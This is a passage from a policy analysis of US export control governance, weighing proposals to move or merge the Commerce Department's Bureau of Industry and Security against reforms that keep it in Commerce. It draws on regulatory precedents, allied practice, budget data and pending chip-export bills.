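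A more modest version of the worry is reasonable. As the article pointed out, someone would have to decide whether to keep Commerce's regulations or merge them with State's, and which electronic system exporters should use to apply. The bill's sponsors would have needed answers to both questions before applications arrived. Control over satellite and firearm exports has moved between departments without stopping those exports, but each was a small part of the system.

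After the transition, Defense might still license exports more slowly than Commerce, since delays to civilian trade do it little harm. State's slower licensing of satellites gives this some support, though State was also applying a different law. The argument depends on Commerce being fast, which is now harder to defend. According to Warren's letter, the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, even though BIS processed 20% fewer applications than its 2019–2023 average.

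The war in Iran is another reason for caution about moving export control to Defense. Transport Topics reported that the war had diverted senior officials' attention from technology exports since late February 2026. Defense was under pressure from fighting the war and would probably have had even less time for commercial licenses, though that is a guess.

### Lost expertise and committee politics

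A move can lose useful capacity, as happened in the firearms transfer, when the embassy staff who had inspected buyers stayed at State. The 2022 bill would have risked a similar loss on a larger scale, because it would have moved only a fifth of the money and none of the senior executives.

BIS has lost expertise even while staying in Commerce, since many longtime officials have left under the current administration. GAO found that BIS had not assessed how many staff it needs in the long term, or what skills they should have. Without that assessment, neither supporters nor opponents of a transfer can say with much confidence what a new office would need.

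The objection about congressional committees concerns the politics of a move more than its results. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee now oversee BIS. Moving it to Defense would give the Armed Services committees a strong claim to that oversight, and the current committees would probably resist. Gilman names "multiple competing congressional committee jurisdictions" as one reason not to expect major change at Commerce. There is no sign that this rivalry stopped the 2022 bill, which expired before any committee acted on it.

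## Proposals for a single or independent export control agency

Defense, State and Treasury have their own interests in whether a sale goes ahead. Some reformers would therefore give export control to a separate body, as Senator Jake Garn tried to do in the 1980s with his proposed Office of Strategic Trade. The Obama administration planned a single agency in 2010, mainly to simplify licensing. In 2025 a congressional commission recommended one, mainly to strengthen enforcement.

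### The 2010 plan for a single licensing agency

President Barack Obama ordered a review of export control in August 2009, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the results in April 2010. The reviewers concluded that the system was overly complicated, duplicated work and "tries to protect too much," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*. Two departments kept separate control lists. The three agencies that did most of the licensing handled almost 130,000 licenses a year in total, and none could see the others' licenses.

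At a briefing by the U.S. Department of Defense (2010), officials called their proposal the "four singles": one control list, one licensing agency, one agency to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. The licensing agency would have covered both weapons and dual-use items, so the State and Commerce Departments would both have lost their licensing power.

That June, national security adviser James Jones said the agency would be "an independent entity" under a cabinet-level board that reported to the president, who would nominate the agency's leaders for Senate confirmation, according to SpaceNews. This structure would have made the agency independent of State and Commerce.

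A board like this might have changed the Megaspeed dispute, because Lutnick would have been at most one of several members instead of the official in charge of the process. The other secretaries could perhaps have outvoted him. But if he had persuaded President Trump to wait, the board would have had to wait too.

The Obama administration planned to create a single export control agency and also to loosen controls on some military technology. One of its aims was to increase exports, and it did not blame the system's problems on Commerce's trade promotion. The Washington Times (2010) reported that trade groups praised the wider reform while groups that monitor arms proliferation criticized it. In disputes over BIS, people who want to move export control out of Commerce usually think it is too loose, but the administration's plan shows that a single agency would not necessarily be strict.

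### Why the agency never opened

The administration divided its export control reforms into three phases. It could carry out most of the first two under existing law, but the third, which would merge the control lists and create the agency, required an act of Congress. WilmerHale's *Administration Unveils Proposal for Export Control Reform* says the administration hoped to put the reforms in place over about a year.

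The early phases took most of Obama's presidency. He set up a center in the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate enforcement, and officials combined several lists of restricted foreign buyers into one that exporters could search. They also rewrote most of the Munitions List and moved thousands of less sensitive items, including most commercial satellites, to Commerce's control. When Obama left office, the government still had two control lists and separate licensing offices.

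Republicans won the House in November 2010, before the administration was ready for the third phase. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the new chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supported the goal of boosting exports but doubted the need for "a costly and perhaps unaccountable new federal bureaucracy," according to the Arms Control Association. The administration appears never to have sent Congress a bill to create the agency.

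The proposal for a single agency probably failed because officials left it until last. By the time they had simplified the control lists, exporters had much of what they wanted. Creating the agency was the remaining step and the one most likely to start a fight between congressional committees over who would oversee it.

### The 2025 proposal to merge four offices

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. In 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations*, it asked for more resources for BIS and a task force under the national security adviser. In November 2025 it went much further. The first item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) asks Congress to consider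 a "unified economic statecraft entity" made up of at least four existing offices:

- BIS, from Commerce
- OFAC, the sanctions office, from Treasury
- DTSA, from Defense
- the Office of Export Control Cooperation, which helps other countries run their own export controls, from State

The State Department's weapons licensing office is not among the four, although Congress could add it. Without it, American companies would still have to deal with two licensing systems.

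The commission bases its recommendation on weak enforcement, arguing that China and Russia keep evading export controls and sanctions because responsibility is spread across agencies, which "dilutes accountability and prioritization." The new body would belong to the intelligence community, have law enforcement powers and answer to one cabinet official or the president. The commission does not mention Commerce's conflict of interest in the recommendation.

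Leland Miller, a member of the China Commission, said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that the Secretary of Commerce is "structurally disincentivized from enacting tough policy" because the job includes promoting American business abroad. Miller saw the same problem at Treasury and, to a degree, at State, so his argument counts against all three departments.

Mike Kuiken, who worked on the proposal with Miller, put more emphasis on the seniority of the officials making decisions. He complained that decisions "languish" with mid-level officials in several departments, and hoped that a merged body would send those decisions to a senior leader, "whether in the Department of Commerce, Treasury, or a standalone entity." The commission left that choice to Congress. If Congress chose Commerce, the conflict of interest would remain, and the Commerce Secretary would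 also oversee sanctions and the Pentagon's reviewers.

| | 2010 plan | 2025 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Simpler licensing, focused on fewer items | Stronger enforcement |
| Weapons licensing | Included | Not listed |
| Financial sanctions | Not a stated aim | Included |
| Enforcement | A separate coordinating agency | Included |
| Who supervises it | A cabinet-level board under the president | One cabinet official or the president |
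| Where it sits | Outside existing departments | Left to Congress |

Miller also wanted export controls to be more than "a throw in in a trade negotiation," according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). A merger probably would not achieve this. The Trump administration had already used the H20 control in bargaining, and an agency that answered directly to the president would be at least as easy to use that way.

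The commissioners did not expect quick results. They called the merger a "multi-year process" and recommended separate improvements to BIS in the meantime.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) does not appear to repeat the proposal, and it has no chapter on how the government organizes export control. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the report's 30 recommendations without listing them all, and does not mention a merger. The article describes an amendment to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) that would make exporters of AI chips certify that sales to China do not use up production capacity the United States needs. BIS has required a similar certification for Nvidia's H200 since January 2026.

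No bill to create the merged body seems to have followed by early December 2026. Two bipartisan Senate bills from that June would instead change how BIS works (Bennet, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, 2026; Ripon Advance, *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List*, 2026).

### What "independent" means

"Independent" can mean that an agency is outside the departments or that the president cannot control it. Which kind an agency is depends on who can remove its leaders, who sets its budget and who can overrule its decisions.

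| | Who can remove its leaders | Who sets its budget | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | The president | Congress, after a request from the administration | The other departments by vote, the Secretary of Commerce, the president |
| 2010 agency | The president | Probably the same | Probably its board, then the president |
| 2025 entity | The president | Probably the same | The official it answers to, then the president |
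| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Probably the president, since a 2026 ruling | Congress, mostly from industry fees | Courts and, on exports, the president |
| Federal Reserve | The president, but only for cause | The Federal Reserve | Courts, or Congress by passing a law |

Both plans would take export control away from at least some of the departments that now run it but would leave the president in charge. Neither would make export control nearly as independent as the Federal Reserve.

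A separate agency would have somewhat more control over its money because it would no longer compete with the rest of Commerce in the department's budget request. It would still need the White House budget office and Congress to approve its budget. BIS has faced proposed cuts that drew complaints from both parties, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, and a new agency could face them too. Congress could let the agency charge for licenses, which ECRA now forbids, but relying on fees from exporters would give the agency a new reason to want more exports.

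Congress would also have to decide whether the agency would exercise the president's authority or its own. ECRA gives the authority to the president. To stop the president from overruling the agency's decisions, Congress would have to transfer that authority to the agency, and the president would probably veto the bill.

### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

Congress used to protect agency leaders by letting the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter on June 29, 2026. It overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 case that had allowed such limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

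The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it. Executive power includes issuing regulations that bind private companies, judging cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf. BIS issues such regulations and brings penalty cases, so a successor agency would almost certainly use executive power. A single director would be no better protected from removal than a board, because the Court had rejected similar protection for single directors in 2020 and 2021.

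On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition." Export control has no such tradition. Presidents have directed it for decades, and it is part of foreign policy, where courts usually give presidents more latitude.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum before an agency acts, or a supermajority vote. If the law reserved some seats for the party out of power, a supermajority rule would let those members block a decision.

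In export control, the effect of such rules would depend on the type of decision. If a board could not agree on a license, the exporter could not ship, but if it could not agree to add a company to the Entity List, sales to that company would continue. A supermajority rule might therefore have made it harder both to approve sales of H200 chips to China and to list Megaspeed. Congress could avoid making listings harder by requiring a supermajority only for license approvals, but each license might then take longer.

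Congress can also make agencies follow procedures that courts will enforce. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts export control from most of the usual procedural requirements and from most judicial review. Removing that exemption would limit the president more than creating a new agency would, but it would also let exporters challenge license denials in court.

The ruling did not settle whether the president can directly fire lower-level officials. That question affects the civil servants who make most licensing decisions, whichever agency they work for.

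### The Atomic Energy Commission, split in 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission had a double role like Commerce's. A 1954 law required it both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. In 1961 the commission put its regulators under a separate director, but the same commissioners still supervised both promotion and regulation. Congress tried a similar separation at Commerce in 1985.

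Critics were not satisfied, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission. Its regulatory functions went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Most of the NRC's first staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, so the finding supports the worry that officials take their habits with them. Kemeny's commission also thought the NRC's structure was part of the problem and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator.

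The NRC became much stricter after the accident. Critics later complained that it ignored the benefits of nuclear power and made reactors too slow and expensive to build. However, reactor orders had already collapsed in the 1970s as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The split evidently did not settle how to balance safety against growth, since Congress was still adjusting that balance fifty years later.

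The NRC also licenses exports of reactors and nuclear fuel, so it is probably the closest the United States has come to having an independent export control agency. In May 1980 its commissioners voted 5–0 against sending uranium fuel to India's Tarapur power plant, because India had not accepted international inspections of all its nuclear facilities. President Jimmy Carter and the State Department wanted the sale, and Carter authorized it a month later under a law that let him overrule the NRC unless both houses of Congress objected. The House voted to block the shipment, but the Senate narrowly let it go ahead.

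Here an independent agency reached a different decision from the rest of the executive branch, under the same president and the same law. The president still got his way, but he had to overrule the agency in public and defend the sale in Congress. In the Megaspeed case, by contrast, the public learned of the disagreement only through leaks and a television interview. If Congress could no longer protect an agency's leaders from removal, it could still require the president to publish a reason for overruling them. The requirement might not help much if he could replace them first. Trump removed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, a year before the Slaughter ruling.

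### The aviation regulator's mandate, changed in 1996

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote air travel as well as to keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics said the FAA had been too lenient with the fast-growing airline. Congress amended the law that October to make safety the highest priority and remove the duty to promote air commerce. The FAA kept its staff, its place in the Transportation Department, and a duty to encourage the development of civil aviation.

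Congress's change to the FAA's mandate did not prevent later complaints that the agency was too close to the companies it regulated. Seven years after the change, the FAA began a program that treated airlines as its customers. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the FAA's relationship with Southwest Airlines as overly collaborative. Southwest had flown 46 planes that were overdue for crack inspections, and an FAA supervisor had known and let the flights continue.

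Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee found that the FAA had overseen the plane's design poorly, letting Boeing employees do much of the safety approval work, and that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. The FAA relied on Boeing partly because it had too few specialists, which the wording of its mandate could not fix.

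The risk of death on American commercial flights nevertheless fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA, which credits a voluntary safety team it ran with the industry. Better aircraft also helped, so the drop is only weak evidence that the 1996 change improved safety. But the drop does suggest that working closely with an industry is not always a sign of capture.

The equivalent for export control would be to remove the economic aims from ECRA and the order that directs the head of BIS to "foster, promote, and develop" commerce. This would be cheaper than a new agency and might affect close cases, but the FAA's experience suggests the effect would be small.

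### The offshore oil regulator, broken up after 2010

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety rules on their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency to be split up. By October 2011 one bureau managed leasing, another enforced safety rules, and a separate office collected the money.

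The Interior Department's 2011 arrangement for leasing and safety is the closest parallel to Commerce. The two bureaus had separate directors, but both reported to the same assistant secretary and ultimately to the Secretary of the Interior. Commerce had in effect done the same with export promotion and control in the 1980s.

In January 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill went further and recommended an independent safety agency inside the Interior Department, with a director who served a fixed term, but Congress did not create one.

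The reorganization separated the department's staff, but GAO found in 2016 that many of the old problems remained. The safety bureau still used investigation and enforcement policies from before the disaster, and it had made limited progress in correcting weaknesses that GAO and others had known about for years.

The bureau tightened its requirements for keeping wells under control in 2016, under Obama, and loosened them in 2019, under Trump. BIS similarly tightened its firearms rules in 2024 and loosened them in 2025. Each reversal followed a change of president, with no change to the bureau or the law.

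None of the three cases isolates the effect of separation, because the government also changed rules, budgets or leaders after each disaster. The cases do show that habits formed while promoting an industry can persist after a reorganization, and that a regulator without enough experts will depend on the industry it regulates.

Export control also differs from all three because its failures can go unnoticed. Plane crashes and oil spills are hard to miss, but no one may ever discover that a chip reached a Chinese military laboratory. An export control agency could be lax for years without facing the kind of inquiry that pushed the other regulators to improve.

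### The cost of a new agency

Ros-Lehtinen's objection to the cost still applies. A separate agency would need its own lawyers, personnel office and secure computers, some of which BIS now gets from Commerce. The 2025 recommendation does not include a cost estimate. BIS requested $450 million for 2027, and a merged agency would also have to pay for OFAC, DTSA and its new intelligence work.

The disruption of a merger might do more harm than the expense of offices and computers. BIS is already short of experienced staff and slow to issue licenses, and during a merger its managers would spend much of their time settling pay grades, office space and which rules to keep. The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies in 2003, and GAO kept the department's management on its list of high-risk programs for decades.

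A report by the think tank CSIS, *A New Organizational Paradigm for Economic Statecraft at the U.S. State Department*, presents evidence from Canada, Britain and Australia, which each merged their foreign aid agencies into their foreign ministries to make policy more coherent. Five years after Canada's merger, an international review found no material improvement. British auditors found that Britain's foreign ministry had no way to measure whether it had achieved the gains it promised. Canada and Britain also lost experienced staff.

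Foreign aid is quite different from export control, and these governments moved an agency into a ministry instead of taking several agencies out of ministries. But any merger that depends on engineers and investigators who could earn more elsewhere risks losing staff. CSIS doubts that a single lead agency would overcome rivalry between departments and proposes a White House council with authority over all of them.

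Supporters of the merger can answer that the present system also has drawbacks, such as duplicated work and sanctions officials who don't know what export officials are doing. Kuiken's model is the sanctions reform that followed the September 11, 2001, attacks, when Treasury brought intelligence officers into its sanctions work. That reform is a good argument for giving export control officials better intelligence, but it doesn't show that they need a new agency, because Treasury made the change within an existing department.

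### Would debate between departments survive?

The commission wants the new body to be "unencumbered by the interagency processes." This would speed up decisions but also remove a check. The Pentagon could stop the transfer of jet engine technology to China in 1991 because it had its own experts and its own access to the president. Under the merger, DTSA's reviewers would work for the same person as the licensing officers.

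The Secretary of Defense could still object to a sale, but would have fewer people to explain what a particular machine or chip can do. The other departments would find it harder to prove that a sale was dangerous if the head of the new agency favored exports, and Commerce would find it harder to defend a harmless sale if the head were too strict.

Jordan Schneider, who interviewed the commissioners for ChinaTalk, raised the related concern that other officials will still want to promote exports, keep financial markets stable or hold down oil prices, wherever the agency sits. A merger would move their arguments to the cabinet or the White House. That might help when a decision has stalled, as the listing of Megaspeed did, but the president has no time to settle hundreds of licensing disputes a year.

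Congress could preserve some debate between agencies by leaving DTSA at the Pentagon and giving it a right to appeal the new agency's decisions. The cabinet-level board in the 2010 plan might have done something similar. Each such safeguard would leave control less unified and bring back some of the delay the merger is supposed to end.

### Capture of a single-purpose agency

The main advantage of an agency that only regulates exports is that, unlike Commerce, it would not have a Secretary who also announces export deals. But it would still deal with exporters every day, hire people from their industries and depend on them for technical information. It might therefore treat exporters as customers, as the FAA continued to treat airlines after it lost its duty to promote air commerce.

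The danger may be greater for AI chips because one company, Nvidia, dominates the market. Today a lobbyist who wins over Commerce may still face opposition from Defense, State and Energy. With a single agency, lobbyists would have fewer officials to persuade. But the agency's reputation would depend entirely on export control, so its leaders could not make up for a scandal over smuggled chips by pointing to record sales.

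The new agency could also become too strict, as the NRC's critics say happened with reactors, because officials get blamed for a dangerous export but few people notice when they refuse a harmless sale. ECRA's economic aims would counter this tendency if Congress kept them, and exporters would surely complain to the president, who could replace the agency's head.

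## Proposals that leave export control in Commerce

Congress is much closer to changing how the Commerce Department runs export control than to moving it out of the department. By early December 2026, three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment were on their way into the annual defense bill, and several others on licensing had made some progress. All of them would leave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in Commerce.

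### The case for Commerce

Most dual-use items are ordinary commercial products. To control a machine tool or a chip sensibly, officials have to know what it can do, who else makes it, and what refusing a license would cost. BIS works on such questions regularly. According to GAO, in 2023 it handled 3,700 requests to classify products, 3,411 requests to determine whether a transaction needed a license, and nearly 38,000 license applications.

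BIS also relies on companies to apply its rules. Since most exports need no license, the exporter itself usually classifies the product and checks the buyer, and BIS may never see the sale. Companies may do this more carefully, and report more of their own mistakes, if they know and trust the officials. This benefit is hard to measure, and the threat of a large fine would encourage cooperation with any department.

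The argument about costs is stronger. Officials get blamed for dangerous exports but rarely for refusing harmless ones, so a security department would tend to refuse too many exports, and Commerce is the obvious department to object. But Commerce could object without running the process, by advising a committee that Defense or State chaired.

Supporters can also point out that Defense, State and Energy already review Commerce's decisions and can outvote it on a license. This check works only if the reviewers have the same information as BIS, and GAO found that they often do not.

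### How four allies arrange it

In Britain, Germany and Japan, the ministry that controls dual-use exports also promotes trade. The Dutch foreign ministry does both as well.

| Country | Who controls dual-use exports | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Department for Business and Trade | Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence, through a joint licensing unit |
| Germany | An export office under the economics ministry | Other ministries, and a cabinet committee in the most sensitive cases |
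| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) | Other ministries, when METI consults them |
| Netherlands | Foreign ministry, while a customs office issues the licenses | Other ministries, when the foreign ministry consults them |

None of the four allies assigns export control to its defense ministry. This only weakly supports the American arrangement, because the allies could all share the same bias.

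Germany and Japan each had an export scandal in the 1980s. The German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant, and Germany then tightened its laws. In 1992 it moved export control out of its general economics office into a separate one, but it merged the two again in 2001. Both offices answered to the economics ministry, so the split resembled the one Congress made at Commerce. In 2014 the economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, suggested that the foreign ministry should take over decisions on arms exports, but his ministry kept them.

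In Japan, Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and the trade ministry approved the exports based on false paperwork. Japan raised the penalties and gave the ministry more staff, but it did not move export control to another agency.

A recent Japanese case supports the argument about technical knowledge. In 2020 Tokyo police arrested three executives of Ohkawara Kakohki, which makes industrial spray dryers, for exporting machines that could supposedly help produce biological weapons. Officials at METI, who knew the industry, had at first doubted the police's reading of the export rules. Their doubts proved justified when prosecutors dropped the charges and, in 2025, a high court ruled that the investigation had been illegal.

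The British criticism is the closest to the American one. Campaigners against the arms trade have long objected that one department both promoted and licensed weapons exports. But in early 2016 the head of that department's licensing office told his minister that his instinct was to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over the war in Yemen. The Foreign Secretary advised continuing the sales, and they continued. In 2025 Britain moved the promotion of arms exports to the Ministry of Defence, which also advises on licenses and so now has part of the same conflict.

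In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML, the leading maker of equipment for printing chips, to send one of its most advanced machines to China. The next year, after heavy American pressure, it let the license lapse, though the same ministry was still in charge.

### Staff and budget

Many people who want to keep BIS at Commerce say that it mainly needs more money and staff.

| Fiscal year | BIS funding | Funded positions |
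|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $93 million | 403 |
| 2022 | $141 million, plus $22 million because of the war in Ukraine | – |
| 2024 | About $190 million | 585 |
| 2025 | $191 million | – |
| 2026 | $235 million | – |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | 1,077 |

Funding rose 52% after inflation between 2013 and 2024, but the licensing staff grew by only one position, from 217 to 218. More than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications technology from foreign adversaries, which is separate from export control. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. License applications rose 53% between 2013 and 2023, from about 114 per licensing position to 174.

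Congress has also held down BIS's budget. For 2026, the administration asked for a 59% increase, and a House bill would have provided it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate's version offered 10.5%, the same outlet reported in *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, an increase of about 23%.

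The 2027 request would expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his testimony as head of BIS. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. The advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Congress to fund the increase. Lutnick's request to nearly double the bureau's budget makes it hard to argue that a trade department underfunds export control.

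More capacity would surely help BIS inspect buyers, investigate smuggling and review applications. Any shortage of inspectors or engineers would remain if BIS moved to another department, so for these tasks its capacity probably matters more than which department it belongs to.

But BIS stopped adding parties to the Entity List for at least nine months from October 2025, even though its budget rose during that time, which looks more like a decision than a lack of capacity. More staff also would not have settled the two clearest disagreements between departments, over jet engines in 1991 and Megaspeed in 2026, because officials in both cases knew enough to act but disagreed about what to do.

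### GAO's four recommendations

In the first of its June 2025 recommendations, GAO said BIS should plan its workforce more than a year ahead. BIS officials said unpredictable funding had kept them from doing so. BIS had prepared a five-year plan in 2016, but its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after 2017, and the employees who had worked on it had left. In 2024 BIS wrote a new assessment of its needs and said it had used a staffing model, but the material it gave GAO did not include the model. Congress therefore has little basis for judging whether 1,077 positions is the right number.

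GAO also wanted the reviewing departments to get all the relevant information on each application. BIS writes reports on how risky a foreign buyer appears to be and keeps them on a classified website that few people at Defense or Energy can open. Energy officials said they did not always know that a report existed. BIS processes applications in one computer system, and the other departments review them in a second, which the Pentagon runs. BIS said the Pentagon was responsible for adding functions to the second system, so Commerce is not solely to blame. CyberScoop reports that a bipartisan House bill from Jason Crow and Tom Kean would upgrade BIS's technology.

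The last two recommendations concern the conditions that departments attach to licenses. BIS had removed some conditions, relying on a memo it wrote in 2014. Defense officials said the memo was outdated and did not give BIS the right to act alone. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing a condition and agree with them on new written guidance.

Commerce accepted all four recommendations in 2025. That December it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists all four as open.

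This damages the case for leaving export control in Commerce, which depends partly on other departments checking Commerce's work. BIS could let more reviewers see its reports and consult them about conditions without a new law or much money.

### Complaints that BIS is too distant from industry

Critics usually accuse BIS of being too close to exporters, but since 2025 trade lawyers have complained that it is too distant from them. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) says that the bureau engaged less with the public and processed licenses more slowly, amid high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* observes that the 2027 budget request would spend almost all the new money on enforcement and very little on licensing support.

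Law firms' complaints are predictable because their clients want quick approvals. Still, if BIS talks to companies less, it will know less about their products and foreign competitors, and that knowledge is the main advantage people claim for Commerce. Its distance from companies has not made BIS reliably strict either, since it approved about 880,000 AI chips for China in the same period.

Some members of Congress also object to the delays. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the Republican Darrell Issa introduced a bill that would require BIS to decide on licenses within 90 days and GAO to audit the process. *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from the committee's Democrats, describes the backlog as a serious harm to American industry. In April 2026, the committee passed a Meeks bill to speed up licensing, along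 with one to station more export control officers abroad, according to the Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills*.

The existing 90-day limit does not count several kinds of delay. A stricter deadline would help exporters, but it could lead to worse decisions if the reviewing departments ran out of time to object.

### Stricter defaults for China

Michael McCaul's 2023 review, besides its attack on BIS's record, called for a tougher default on sales to China and a stronger role for the security departments. Its complaints about procedure suggest some specific remedies:

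- The Operating Committee could decide by majority vote, so that its Commerce chair could no longer side with a minority.
- Defense, State and Energy could get the right to appeal when BIS classifies a product.
- They could have more time to appeal a license they oppose.

Each remedy would remove a power that Commerce has only because it runs the process. Moving BIS to Defense would also remove those powers from Commerce, but it would cost much more and give them to another single department.

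Congress has enacted few of these proposals. The clearest result so far is the 2025 law that requires Commerce to report to Congress each year. The reports cover license applications and end-use checks for companies on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*.

In November 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended urgent changes to BIS that could be made while Congress considered a merger. One was an intelligence unit inside the bureau, with analysts from the intelligence agencies, to find out how smugglers evade the controls. The unit would give the bureau more information but would not correct any bias in how Commerce uses it. In the Megaspeed case, officials outside Commerce already had intelligence but could not get Lutnick to act on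 it.

The commission also wanted a "policy of denial" for exports to China that now face a "presumption of denial." An exporter can overcome a presumption with a good enough argument, but a policy would leave officials much less room to approve the sale. The change would limit the effect of any bias at Commerce, since staff who favored exports would have fewer chances to act on that preference, but it would also block more sales that are harmless.

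BIS did the opposite in January 2026, when it dropped the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 chip. The president could have the commission's policy changed just as easily if it existed only in BIS's regulations, so Congress would have to write it into law to prevent that.

The commission also had no success with its proposal to let Chinese companies rent, but not buy, the most advanced exportable chips. It thought BIS could monitor rented chips more closely than sold ones and cut off suspicious customers. The administration has since allowed some sales and restricted rentals.

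Another proposal was to reward whistleblowers, as Treasury does. BIS's 2026 appropriation already lets it pay informers, so the proposal would set up a regular program with larger incentives. Tips could be particularly useful for detecting smuggling, which leaves few traces in licensing records.

### The bills on licensing and the Entity List

McCaul introduced the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026) in April. It leaves BIS in Commerce and does not change who chairs the committees, although his staff's review had criticized both arrangements. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 43–1, and Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced a Senate version in June, according to *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from Cramer's office.

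BIS can send a company an "is-informed letter," which tells it that a particular export needs a license even though the published rules do not require one. Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) notes that exporters have been unsure what these letters mean for them. Under the bill, licenses that result from such letters would go through the usual review by other departments. As introduced in the House, the bill would also cancel a letter 60 days after BIS issued a license under it, unless BIS published the requirement. This provision could end a restriction that BIS failed to publish, although the bill is meant to tighten control.

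The second problem is that "presumption of denial" has no published standard. BIS would have 90 days to publish the factors licensing officers should consider. Publishing them would be a much milder step than a policy of denial, but it would make approvals that depart from the usual practice easier to identify.

The third is outside advice. BIS would need eight technical advisory committees, on subjects from computing to biotechnology, each with equal numbers of security experts, industry specialists and academics. The committees would meet at least every 120 days. This sensibly answers both complaints about industry, since BIS would hear from companies regularly but companies could not dominate the committees.

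The Entity List bill, from Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly, would make the interagency committee vote on each proposal within 30 days unless its members unanimously agreed to wait. According to a summary that Ripon Advance cites, every member would have an equal voice.

This is the reform most relevant to Megaspeed, but its effect depends on whether Defense could start the 30 days by submitting a proposal or would still have to wait for the Commerce chair to circulate it. A deadline for publishing the result would also help.

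| Bill | Problem it addresses | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| BIS License Administration Enhancement Act | Unpublished requirements, vague standards, weak outside advice | Passed House committee; introduced in Senate in June 2026 |
| Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act | Delayed votes on the Entity List | Introduced in House in March and Senate in June 2026 |
| H.R. 8289 | Slow licensing | Passed House committee in April 2026 |
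| H.R. 4505 | Too few officers abroad | Passed House committee in April 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Freedom to approve sales of advanced chips to China | Agreed for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggled chips | Agreed for the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Foreign sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Agreed for the defense bill |

### The chip measures in the defense bill

Senator Jim Banks, who as a House member wrote the 2022 bill to move export control to the Pentagon, is now the main sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act. He has in effect turned from trying to change who makes export control decisions to trying to limit those decisions. The Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Tom Cotton were among the cosponsors of the version he introduced in April, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports* (2026).

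The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on who can use the chips and for what, or help unauthorized parties get remote access. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents these provisions as writing Trump's existing policy into law.

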